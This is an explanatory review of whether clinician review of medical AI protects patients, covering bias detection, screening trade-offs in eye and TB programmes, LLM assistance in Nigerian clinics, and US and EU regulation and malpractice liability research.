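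Clinicians have particular trouble noticing bias because they see one patient at a time. For *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses*, researchers in 2023 gave ChatGPT-4 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, 19 written cases and changed the patient's race, gender and social status. In one case, a chatbot suggested coronary artery disease for Black men, white men and white women, but not for Black women or for Hispanic patients of either sex. A doctor treating a Black woman would see a list of diagnoses without coronary artery disease, and no sign that the chatbot had suggested it for a white woman with the same symptoms. Sagona, Dai and colleagues, in *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans*, make the general point that clinicians struggle to tell when an algorithm is biased, by how much and in which direction.

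A biased AI may also reinforce people's own mistakes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) found that people became worse at deciding when to rely on an AI if it had been trained on too few examples of some kinds of cases. The AI's bias also combined with their tendency to ignore how common a condition is, and the effect grew during the experiment until it influenced their judgements even before they saw the AI's advice. If the same happens to clinicians, having them answer first would not fully protect patients from a biased AI.

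### The case that review reassures more than it protects

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in The Lancet in June 2026 that human review is more a symbolic reassurance than a real protection. Their summary, reproduced in *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026), gives three reasons. The first is that AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale. The second is that oversight by a single, supposedly neutral reviewer fails to detect harm to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once, such as Black women. The third is that constraints, including a lack of time, keep clinicians from properly questioning the AI's output.

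The argument about scale has good but narrow support. The cost-based score shows that one poor choice of target can disadvantage Black patients wherever a health system uses the tool, whereas one doctor's prejudice affects only that doctor's patients. But correcting the target would also help patients everywhere the tool is used. AI does not always amplify inequities either, since the chest-pain trial found no added bias.

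The argument about people who face several disadvantages is plausible, and the chatbot that left heart disease off the list for Black women is an example of the problem. Even a hospital that looks for bias can miss it. Suppose an AI detects a disease in 90% of Black men and white women but only 70% of Black women and white men, and the four groups are the same size. Detection is then 80% for Black patients, white patients, men and women, so only an audit that combined race and sex would find the gap. None of the experiments with physicians tested whether they notice this kind of bias.

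Experiments partly support the argument about constraints. They show that clinicians often follow wrong advice, but participants in the heart-sound experiment mostly failed to notice the AI getting worse even without the pressures of a clinic, so more time would not be enough. Clinicians also see too few patients to recognise a pattern in the AI's errors. Suppose a doctor treats 20 people with a disease in each of the two groups from the earlier table and learns about every case the AI missed. There is about a one-in-seven chance that the AI will have missed no more cases in group B than in group A, even though its true miss rate is two and a half times as high in group B. A health system with 1,000 cases in each group would expect 250 misses in group B and 100 in group A.

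In the German breast screening study, radiologists found 20 cancers on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, so "symbolic" is too strong a word for review in general. Abulibdeh and colleagues may well be right about bias in particular, but a direct test would need an AI known to be less accurate for one group and a count of how many of its errors clinicians catch in each group.

### Better review, or review by someone else

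Defenders of human review mostly accept that it often fails, and want to repair it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a proposal by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen for hospitals to provide what effective review requires, such as enough time and authority, from the purchase of a system until its retirement. This would help with errors that a clinician can see in the patient, but even then a doctor cannot tell from one patient's record that a score underestimates the needs of Black patients.

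*Man, Machine, or Both?* (August 2026) argues for pairing clinicians with AI, citing research on skin lesions by Tschandl and colleagues in which people and AI together did better than either alone, and less experienced clinicians gained the most. These results are a good reason to keep clinicians involved, but Groh and colleagues found that overall accuracy can rise while the accuracy gap between patient groups widens.

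Others would move the job of finding bias away from the individual clinician. The law professor W. Nicholson Price argues that oversight relies too heavily on clinicians reviewing each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). In UC Davis Health's *Why human review is key to the success of AI*, Courtney Lyles calls for a human in the loop in the form of a panel that examines the model itself. In Lyles's study, specialists in medicine, epidemiology, behavioural science, engineering and data science examined what a medical imaging model based its predictions on. They looked for "shortcut features", patterns that seem medically meaningful but reflect bias in the data. The study also recommends including patient advocates and community members.

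Abulibdeh and colleagues go further and propose, as one of three remedies, community-owned governance with the power to suspend a harmful system. This would address a weakness of case-by-case review, because a doctor who rejects one biased recommendation leaves the AI in use for the next patient. But a community body could act on hidden bias only if it received results broken down by patient group.

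Another remedy is to treat the AI as one participant in a discussion about the patient's care. In Uniklinikum Dresden's *SherlockMS and the Case of the Blind Watchdog*, a humorous retelling of the article, this includes asking the AI for its sources and level of confidence. Those questions could expose a weak diagnosis, but they would do little about an accurate, high-confidence score that predicts the wrong outcome.

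The third remedy would use malpractice or anti-discrimination law to shift liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy AI. This would give those organisations a stronger reason to look for bias, and they are better placed to find it. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the fault in the cost-based score by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score. A health system can make that comparison from its own records, but a doctor deciding about a single patient cannot.

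## Does requiring a clinician widen or narrow access to care?

Clinician review can help only the patients whose cases clinicians have time to review. Agweyu and colleagues report that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. If clinics serving a million people used AI at two million visits a year, and a physician spent five minutes reviewing its output each time, the reviews would take about 167,000 hours a year. That would occupy 98 physicians working 1,700 hours each, which is 2.5% of the physicians serving a million people at the OECD average but about a third of those in sub-Saharan Africa.

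A health service that cannot spare a third of its physicians must offer the AI to fewer patients, have less qualified staff review its output, or go without review. But reaching more patients does little good if their care is poor. Agweyu and colleagues report that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system.

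### Accuracy and reach

The share of cases that a screening programme finds is the share of patients it reaches multiplied by the sensitivity of its test. Suppose a test is 95% sensitive when clinicians review every result, but there are only enough clinicians to test 40% of patients. The programme finds 38% of cases (0.40 × 0.95). If the unreviewed test is 85% sensitive and reaches 90% of patients, the programme finds 76.5% of cases. It would find more cases without review even if it reached only 45% of patients.

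This calculation leaves out false alarms and what happens after the test. The table applies the calculation to 10,000 people with diabetes, 1,000 of whom have eye damage that needs treatment. It assumes a specificity of 95% with review and 85% without.

| | Reviewed test | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Cases found | 380 | 765 |
| Cases missed among people tested | 20 | 135 |
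| Cases among people not tested | 600 | 100 |
| False alarms | 180 | 1,215 |
| Total referrals | 560 | 1,980 |

The AI finds twice as many cases as the reviewed test but sends three and a half times as many people to an eye specialist. If the specialists have only 900 appointments and see referred patients in no particular order, they will see about 348 of the AI's 765 cases, whereas they could see all 380 found by the reviewed test. The AI keeps its advantage only if the district has nearly 1,000 appointments or can put the most urgent patients first.

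The AI also gives a false all-clear to 135 people, compared with 20 for the reviewed test. Some of these people may ignore later symptoms because they believe their eyes are healthy. But the reviewed test leaves 600 people with eye damage untested, and they get no warning.

### Eye screening without a reader

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices any change in vision, so guidelines recommend regular eye checks. In autonomous screening, a clinic worker photographs the retina and software determines whether the patient needs a specialist. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first such system, now called LumineticsCore, for adults in 2018. In the main trial, its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 91%.

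*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. One group had the AI eye test at their diabetes clinic and got the result immediately. Staff explained to the other group why eye checks matter and referred them to an eye care provider. Within six months, all 81 patients in the AI group had completed an eye check, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group.

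The 100% figure is unsurprising because these patients were already at the clinic when they had the test. A camera in the same clinic that sent images to a human reader might have done as well. The researchers considered a comparison with remote reading but chose referral because it was the standard of care. The trial therefore shows the benefit of offering the test at the clinic, but not how much of that benefit depends on removing the human reader.

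The AI flagged 25 of the 81 patients. Measured against a retina specialist's review of the images, its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 78.9%, which implies that 10 of the 25 had the disease and 15 did not. The 16 patients in the AI group who then saw an eye care provider had all been flagged. In the referral group, 18 patients saw a provider, and none turned out to have the disease. The researchers' affiliations include Digital Diagnostics, which makes the system.

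Patients seem more likely to attend a specialist appointment after AI screening. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, pooled six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend (confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The evidence is low-certainty because results varied widely between studies and several studies combined AI screening with reminders or phone calls. Attendance rose most, by 37 and 42 percentage points, where AI screening replaced a policy of referring everyone with diabetes.

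Part of the benefit comes from speed. In a Rwandan trial that Leigh and colleagues include, the AI read every patient's images. The researchers randomly assigned patients with signs of disease to get their results immediately or three to five days later, after a human had graded the images. Attendance was 51.5% with immediate results and 39.6% with delayed ones. Leigh and colleagues point out that a human reader at the clinic could also give immediate results, but few clinics have one.

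Many patients never reach a specialist, even when they get a fast result. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a programme in Rwanda that used AI to screen 827 people. The screening had a sensitivity of 92%, but only 53.4% of those referred for diabetic eye disease attended. If people with and without the disease were equally likely to attend, specialists saw about half of the screened patients who had it. Chen and Chen (2026), in *From validation to public health impact*, list other reasons programmes lose patients, including unreadable images, late results and a shortage of treatment. In three of the six studies that Leigh and colleagues pooled, between 29% and 58% of images were too poor to grade. Patients with ungradable images still need a person to examine them or take better photographs.

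The best evidence on who benefits comes from Johns Hopkins Medicine, a US health system that introduced LumineticsCore in some of its primary care clinics from 2020. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compared these clinics with others in the same system, using the records of more than 17,000 patients a year. The table shows the share of patients with diabetes who had an eye check that year, by AI or by a specialist.

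| Patients | AI clinics, 2019 | AI clinics, 2021 | Other clinics, 2019 | Other clinics, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46.1% | 54.5% | 40.4% | 40.3% |
| Black | 45.5% | 57.4% | 40.9% | 39.7% |
| White | 45.7% | 51.0% | 40.5% | 40.4% |
| On Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) | 30.2% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 31.6% |
| From the least deprived areas | 53.7% | 53.7% | 39.5% | 40.0% |
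| From the most deprived areas | 45.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% | 38.4% |
| Preferring a language other than English | 45.5% | 47.7% | 37.1% | 37.5% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate rose 7.6 percentage points more at the AI clinics than at the others. The gains were largest among several groups that often miss out on care. However, Black and white patients at the AI clinics started with almost the same rate, so there was little gap between them for the AI to close. The gap between Asian and Black patients, the researchers' main racial comparison, fell from 15.6 points to 3.5, but that result relies on only about 200 Asian patients. The improvement for patients on Medicaid is better evidence of greater equity.

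Patients who preferred a language other than English may have gained little, but the AI clinics had too few of them to be sure. The study was not randomised, and the pandemic disrupted care between the two years. It also counted eye checks without tracking whether patients went on to get treatment.

### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Screening programmes often use chest X-rays to look for tuberculosis (TB), a bacterial infection that usually affects the lungs. In its TB screening guidelines, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2021) accepted software "in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence, but WHO (2025) kept it in a later guideline. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* reports on WHO's independent assessment of newer products.

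WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains the decision. An expert group compared three software products, each set to 90% sensitivity, with human readers. Accuracy varied between settings for both software and people, and the ranges overlapped so much that the group saw little difference between the two. The group added that the comparison might be unfair to the software, because in many places the person reading the X-ray has no training in radiology. The software's main drawback is that it screens only for TB, while a radiologist might also notice a tumour on the same image.

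Programmes send patients flagged by the software for a confirmatory laboratory test, usually of sputum, which catches false alarms even though no clinician has read the X-ray. Patients who get an all-clear are not usually tested, so the test does not find the cases that the software misses.

Delhi has used this approach on a large scale. The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) reports that health workers screened 168,568 residents of urban slums between July 2025 and March 2026. The software flagged 18,377 people, of whom 16,866 completed a molecular test and 877 had TB. The programme tested about 19 people for each case it confirmed. It screened people whether or not they had symptoms, which matters because more than 40% of the people with confirmed TB in India's national TB survey reported none of the usual symptoms. The published figures cannot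 show how many cases the software missed.

*AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the software with radiologists in ordinary practice. The researchers ran it on old X-rays of 93,319 patients from county hospitals and township health centres in Yichang, China, then checked its readings and the radiologists' against the official TB register.

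| | Radiologists | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 679 | 13,515 |
| Confirmed TB cases among them | 70 | 229 |
| Share of all 273 confirmed cases | 25.6% | 83.9% |
| Share of flags that were confirmed cases | 10.3% | 1.7% |

The AI found every case that the radiologists found and 159 more, but it raised about 81 extra flags for each extra case. The comparison probably understates the radiologists' performance, because the researchers credited them with a case only if the report's conclusion named TB. They may have counted a radiologist who wrote that a patient had a lung infection and needed more tests as missing the case. Some of the AI's apparent false alarms may also have been TB cases that nobody confirmed.

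Jiang and colleagues suggest that radiologists read only the X-rays that the AI flags, which would reduce their reading by 85.5%. The share of cases found could range from 25.6% to 83.9%, depending on how often radiologists accept the flags. If they judged the flagged X-rays as they had the first time, they would dismiss 159 of the 229 cases and lose the whole benefit of the AI. Sending every flagged patient for a sputum test would avoid this, but a health service would have to pay for 13,515 tests, or about 59 per case. Testing only the 4,618 patients with an AI score above 0.75, who include 189 of the cases, would reduce this to about 24 tests per case.

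Adding a cheap blood test before the sputum test to reduce false alarms did not improve screening with the software, according to IDSA Reporter's *Adding CRP to CAD-guided TB screening offers no benefit* (2026). The blood test measures C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation.

### When a health worker reviews a language model

Eye and TB screening each involve one question about one image. Primary care is much broader, and where physicians are scarce, the person reviewing the AI's advice may have little medical training. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues studied this situation at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025 (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026).

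The 21 health workers in the study were community health extension workers, who train for three years and are often the main providers in rural public clinics. For each of 660 patient visits, a health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan, including tests and prescriptions. An LLM then commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the patient independently, so neither plan affected the patient's treatment. The physician then compared the health worker's plans from before and after the LLM's advice, without being told which was which. During the first weeks, a software fault kept the plans in the same order, so the physicians' ratings come only from the 491 later visits.

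Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. They said the LLM had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, but the physicians saw much less improvement.

| Physicians' judgement of the plan | Before advice | Change after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Contains any error | 64% | −0.9 points (could be chance) |
| Lacks a necessary diagnosis | 43% | none |
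| Lacks a necessary medicine | 38% | −2.5 points |
| Lacks necessary care instructions | 41% | −2.2 points |
| Includes a wrong or unnecessary medicine | 21% | +0.4 points (could be chance) |
| Tests unlikely to be useful, per 100 patients | 8.0 | +2.2 |

The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, which gave them a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. After the LLM's advice, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive, which the LLM had not recommended dropping. They also added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, but only one of each was positive. Treatment for the three conditions did not clearly improve.

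The health workers did little to filter the LLM's advice. The LLM recommended 3.8 changes per patient, and Abaluck and colleagues used another model, GPT-5, to judge whether each change would bring the plan closer to the physician's. The published averages imply that health workers followed 37% of the changes that would bring it closer and 34% of those that would take it further away.

The health workers' notes may have been part of the problem. When the researchers gave the LLM the physician's notes on the patient's symptoms instead, its recommendations on laboratory tests improved. But it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

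A separate panel of academic physicians read the written plans for 59 of the patients and judged that the LLM's advice reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined these patients saw a reduction of only 4 points, which could be chance. Most of the disagreement seems to concern patients with high blood pressure, for whom the LLM recommended more treatment. The academic physicians may have known more about the long-term risks, or the treating physicians may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep taking the medicine. The panel in the Kenyan trial also rated written records, so the same doubt applies to its ratings.

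These results suggest that a health worker with an LLM is a poor substitute for a physician. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in which adding one physician to a Nigerian public clinic improved care and patients' health. The LLM could still be useful in a clinic with no physician. Health workers in the LLM study said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician, so many of the cases were harder than those they usually manage alone. That study also treated the physician's plan as the standard, and physicians can be wrong.

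### Who gets the AI, and who checks it locally

Clinics for poorer patients have the most to gain from autonomous eye screening, because they are least likely to have a specialist. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI*, the protocol of a US trial, reports that fewer than a third of the country's federally funded safety-net clinics offer eye care on site. It also reports that, among people with diabetes, 8.7% of Black people, 7.1% of Hispanic people and 3.6% of white people have eye disease that threatens their sight.

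*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* cites research by Wu and colleagues showing that US adoption of autonomous AI eye screening lags in under-resourced clinics that serve rural, low-income and minority communities. Use is also low overall. Although the US created a billing code for the screening in 2021, fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had AI screening between 2019 and 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*. These figures may understate current use.

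The pattern was reversed at Johns Hopkins, where patients at the clinics that adopted AI lived in areas with an average household income of about $63,000, compared with $90,000 at the other clinics in 2019. A large health system can buy the equipment and place it where patients most need it, whereas an independent clinic in a poor area has to pay for it itself. But almost all of the Johns Hopkins patients lived in cities, so the result is weak evidence about rural clinics.

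A clinic that gets the AI also needs to know how well it works on its own patients. In Yichang, the same software found 86.7% of TB cases at township health centres but 62.5% at county hospitals, although the county figure comes from 32 cases. *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis* describes a pooled analysis of five South African studies in which another product, set to 90% sensitivity, had a specificity of 44.9%, so it would flag 551 of every 1,000 people without TB. It was also less accurate in people without symptoms, whom mass screening is meant to reach.

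*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes local checking at a screening programme in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. Staff first set the software's threshold so that it would refer 35% of people, the same share as the programme's radiologists had, then adjusted it as results came in. Eight months later, the programme was referring 32.6% of people for a sputum test and finding TB in 4.9% of everyone screened. After staff raised the threshold again, referrals fell below 25% and the yield fell to 4.2%. Per 1,000 people screened, the programme needed at least 76 fewer sputum tests but found seven fewer cases, though some of that difference may reflect who came for screening.

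Tondo could set its first threshold this way because radiologists had already read X-rays there. A clinic that has never had a radiologist has no past readings to use, and may also lack staff who can monitor the results. National programmes could help small clinics, for example by testing the software on patients from several districts and recommending a threshold for each type of clinic. WHO's central assessments help with choosing a product, but the best threshold still depends on how common TB is locally and how many sputum tests the laboratory can run.

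### Two tiers of care

Some people fear that AI will create two tiers of care, in which the rich see a doctor who uses AI and the poor get AI alone. Others argue that many poor patients already have no access to a doctor, so a rule requiring one would leave them with neither. In Lancet extracts reproduced by Pakenham-Walsh, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that, in many poorer countries, oversight that assumes a clinician is always available is "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing".

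The earlier example of 10,000 people with diabetes can help separate these concerns. Suppose the health service keeps the reviewed test for the 4,000 who already get it and offers AI alone to another 5,000.

| Policy | Cases found |
|---|---|
| Reviewed test only | 380 |
| AI alone for everyone reached | 765 |
| Reviewed test for 4,000 people, AI alone for 5,000 | 805 |

The two-tier policy finds the most cases. The second tier gets a less sensitive test (85% instead of 95%), but banning the use of AI without a clinician would leave 425 of that tier's cases unfound. Giving everyone AI without a clinician would treat the two groups equally, but only by finding 40 fewer cases in the first. If specialists can see everyone who is referred, the two-tier policy is therefore better than either alternative, even though it is unequal.

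The fear of two-tier care is better founded when AI replaces a clinician whom poor patients already have. If the health service moved reviewers from a poor district to a rich one because the poor district now had AI, the poor district's patients would lose 10 points of sensitivity and gain nothing unless the AI reached more of them. AI could also make it easier for a government to delay hiring physicians, which would be a serious loss if an extra physician improves patients' health as much as the Nigerian trial suggests. Patients who have only the AI are also less able to get a second opinion when it is wrong, and it may be less accurate for them if its training data came mostly from richer places.

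The argument that AI is better than nothing is also stronger for some tasks than for others. A TB programme can check every flag with a laboratory test, and researchers have measured how many cases the software finds. There is no equivalent test for an LLM that advises on every complaint in primary care, and in Kano its advice hardly improved the care plans. Care that includes a clinician's review is also not always better than care without it. If radiologists in Yichang had to confirm each flag before a patient could have a sputum test, TB might be missed more often in patients with a radiologist than in patients without one.

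Even a district with very few specialists can check some of the AI's work. In the example where AI alone tests 9,000 people, it gives an all-clear to 7,020, including 135 who have the disease. A random sample of 500 of these results would contain about 10 missed cases if the AI performed as expected, and about 19 if it missed twice as many. At five minutes per image, one specialist, who could be in another city, could read the sample in 42 hours, or about a week of work.

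## Who is responsible, and what do the rules require?

Regulators often rely on clinicians to catch a medical AI's errors, but rarely ask for evidence that clinicians do. Toro-Tobon notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union (EU) and the World Health Organization (WHO) all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before it takes effect. Toro-Tobon calls this a flawed solution because it assumes that already busy clinicians can find errors in complex systems whose reasoning they cannot see. Relying on clinicians this way also moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

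This criticism is strongest where a clinician's review replaces other checks. According to Toro-Tobon, regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as a medical device, but often do not regulate risk scores in emergency departments or general-purpose LLMs in primary care.

### When US decision support escapes device regulation

The FDA can require the developer of a medical device to show that it is safe and effective before selling it. A 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the law's four conditions:

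- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings.
- It works from medical information such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

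The thyroid tool and the mammography programs analyse images, so they would count as devices no matter how carefully a clinician reviews their output. Software that suggests diagnoses from typed notes could be exempt, and the clinician's review would then replace the FDA's.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies, including any patient groups it has not been tested on. The software should also flag missing patient data. The FDA does not think a clinician can review advice properly in an emergency, partly because automation bias increases under time pressure. Software that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack in the next 24 hours therefore remains a device.

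The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with the current version on 29 January. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, one of the main changes from the 2022 version concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, the software may recommend one antibiotic, or one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. McDermott Will & Schulte expects developers to bring more products to market without FDA review as a result (*FDA loosens the reins*, 2026).

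This change may not increase over-reliance. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed GPT-4's errors more often when they saw five possible diagnoses than when they saw one. The larger weakness is that the FDA asks for little evidence about the clinician's review. In its guidance, the FDA says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. Such a test might show that physicians understand the screen without showing that they reject wrong advice.

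### European law and WHO guidance

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include many AI medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the Act's rules on human oversight, which require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

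Under the EU AI Act, people who oversee high-risk AI systems must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act names no other cognitive bias and that no reason appears in its legislative history. They also argue that the Act's division of responsibility between developers and the organisations that use AI does not match the causes of automation bias. For example, a developer can warn radiologists about it, but a hospital decides how many scans they must read in an hour.

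People can also be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training on AI and still scored worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and does not require developers to measure the share they actually catch. Its strictest check, separate confirmation by two people, applies only to remote biometric identification.

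These rules do not yet apply to medical AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus amendments took effect in July 2026 and delayed many of the obligations. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the date for AI in medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The EU's existing medical device law continues to apply in the meantime. Device makers had wanted to meet the AI requirements through that law alone, but MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says an exemption was granted for industrial AI but not for medical devices.

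WHO's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models (LLMs that can also handle other data, such as images) is not binding. It warns that automation bias may lead clinicians to overlook errors. It also recommends that governments require independent audits after a model is released at large scale, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. Such an audit could show whether patients are safe when clinicians review the model's output, but only if auditors examine the final decisions as well as the output.

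### The US rule on biased tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive US federal funding. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) extended its rules under this law to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations must not discriminate through these tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

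The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, which are a poor guide to bias. For example, the cost-based risk score relies on past spending, which is not one of the listed characteristics. The general ban would still apply, but the hospital would have no specific duty to look for the problem. The rule does not specify how hospitals should measure bias or require them to test whether clinicians correct it. *AI Bias Liability*, a working paper on the economics of the rule, notes that the rule places the burden directly on those who provide care. These providers may know little about how the developer built the tool.

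The provision is still law, but it is unclear how actively HHS will enforce it. Organisations had to comply by 1 May 2025, and the American College of Radiology warned at the time that changing priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions less clear. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 rule on gender identity, which HHS no longer enforces, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*. HHS (2026) said in June that the rule's core protections remained in effect.

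A new rule under Title VI, the civil rights law on race and national origin, may matter more for AI. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that HHS will no longer use "disparate impact" to determine discrimination under that law. A practice has a disparate impact when it harms one group more, even if nobody intended it, and biased AI usually causes harm this way. Section 1557 is a separate law, but it takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so HHS may become less likely to act against a hospital whose AI serves Black patients worse by accident.

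### Blame for following and blame for refusing

In a malpractice case, a court asks whether the physician acted as a reasonably careful physician would have in the same circumstances. The endocrinologist in the thyroid example could be blamed for accepting the tool's flag or for rejecting it. According to a commentary in Physicians Practice (2026), courts are unlikely to accept an "AI told me so" defence, particularly from a physician who did not exercise independent judgement. But rejecting a correct flag leaves a record that the tool warned of cancer. The court judges the decision after the harm has happened, although the physician had to make it before anyone knew whether the flag was right.

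Courts have given little guidance so far. In *Understanding Liability Risk*, Guha and Mello reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, in health care and elsewhere. US law mostly holds the physician responsible, although hospitals may share the risk (AJMC, 2026). Developers have limited exposure, partly because a manufacturer's liability shrinks when a human user stays in control (*Explainability matters*, 2025). Developers therefore have a legal reason to keep a clinician in the loop even if that clinician catches few errors.

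In focus groups reported by Medical Economics (2025), 18 surgeons from the US and the EU generally accepted that the final responsibility was theirs. Most doubted that manufacturers would bear much liability without a clear defect, though some wanted manufacturers to share it if the surgeon had followed the AI's instructions properly.

### What mock jurors decided

Because most malpractice cases settle out of court or take years, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants read about a radiologist who missed an abnormality. In one case, the patient was treated late and died. Some participants read that the radiologist had no AI. Others read that an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some of this second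 group also learned how often the AI was wrong.

Participants were less likely to blame the radiologist for missing an abnormality when the AI had missed it too than when the AI had found it. Telling them the AI's error rate also reduced the blame. That makes sense, because rejecting a flag seems less careless if most flags are wrong.

The same research group then tested whether the order of work matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes this experiment, published in March 2026. All 282 participants read about a case in which an AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* gives the counts.

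| How the radiologist worked | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag | 106 of 142 (74.7%) |
| Read it once without the AI, then again with the flag | 74 of 140 (52.9%) |

The 22-percentage-point difference is far too large to be due to chance. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* compares these results with the 56.3% who sided with the patient when the radiologist had no AI. That figure must come from a different group of participants, but it suggests that a second reading removes most or all of the legal penalty for rejecting a correct flag. The experiment cannot show whether participants valued the second reading itself or the radiologist judging the scan before seeing the flag.

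A hospital might require two readings because they look careful to a jury. But the harm to the patient was the same in both versions, and in earlier experiments clinicians who judged a case before seeing the AI's advice were not reliably better at rejecting wrong advice.

A larger experiment on treatment decisions also found that agreeing with AI is usually legally safer. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and her physician had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same decision. The researchers included German physicians because German courts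 rely heavily on medical experts, whereas US courts often use lay juries.

| AI's advice and physician's response | Dose given | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | Non-standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard, accepted | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

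US adults rated a dose 0.42 points higher if the AI had recommended it, whether the dose was standard (5.45 against 5.03) or non-standard (5.16 against 4.74). They also rated the standard dose 0.29 points higher than the non-standard one, whatever the AI had advised. These effects added up when the AI recommended the standard dose, so rejecting the advice was rated 0.71 points lower than accepting it. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, the effects worked in opposite directions, and accepting the advice was rated only 0.13 points higher than rejecting it.

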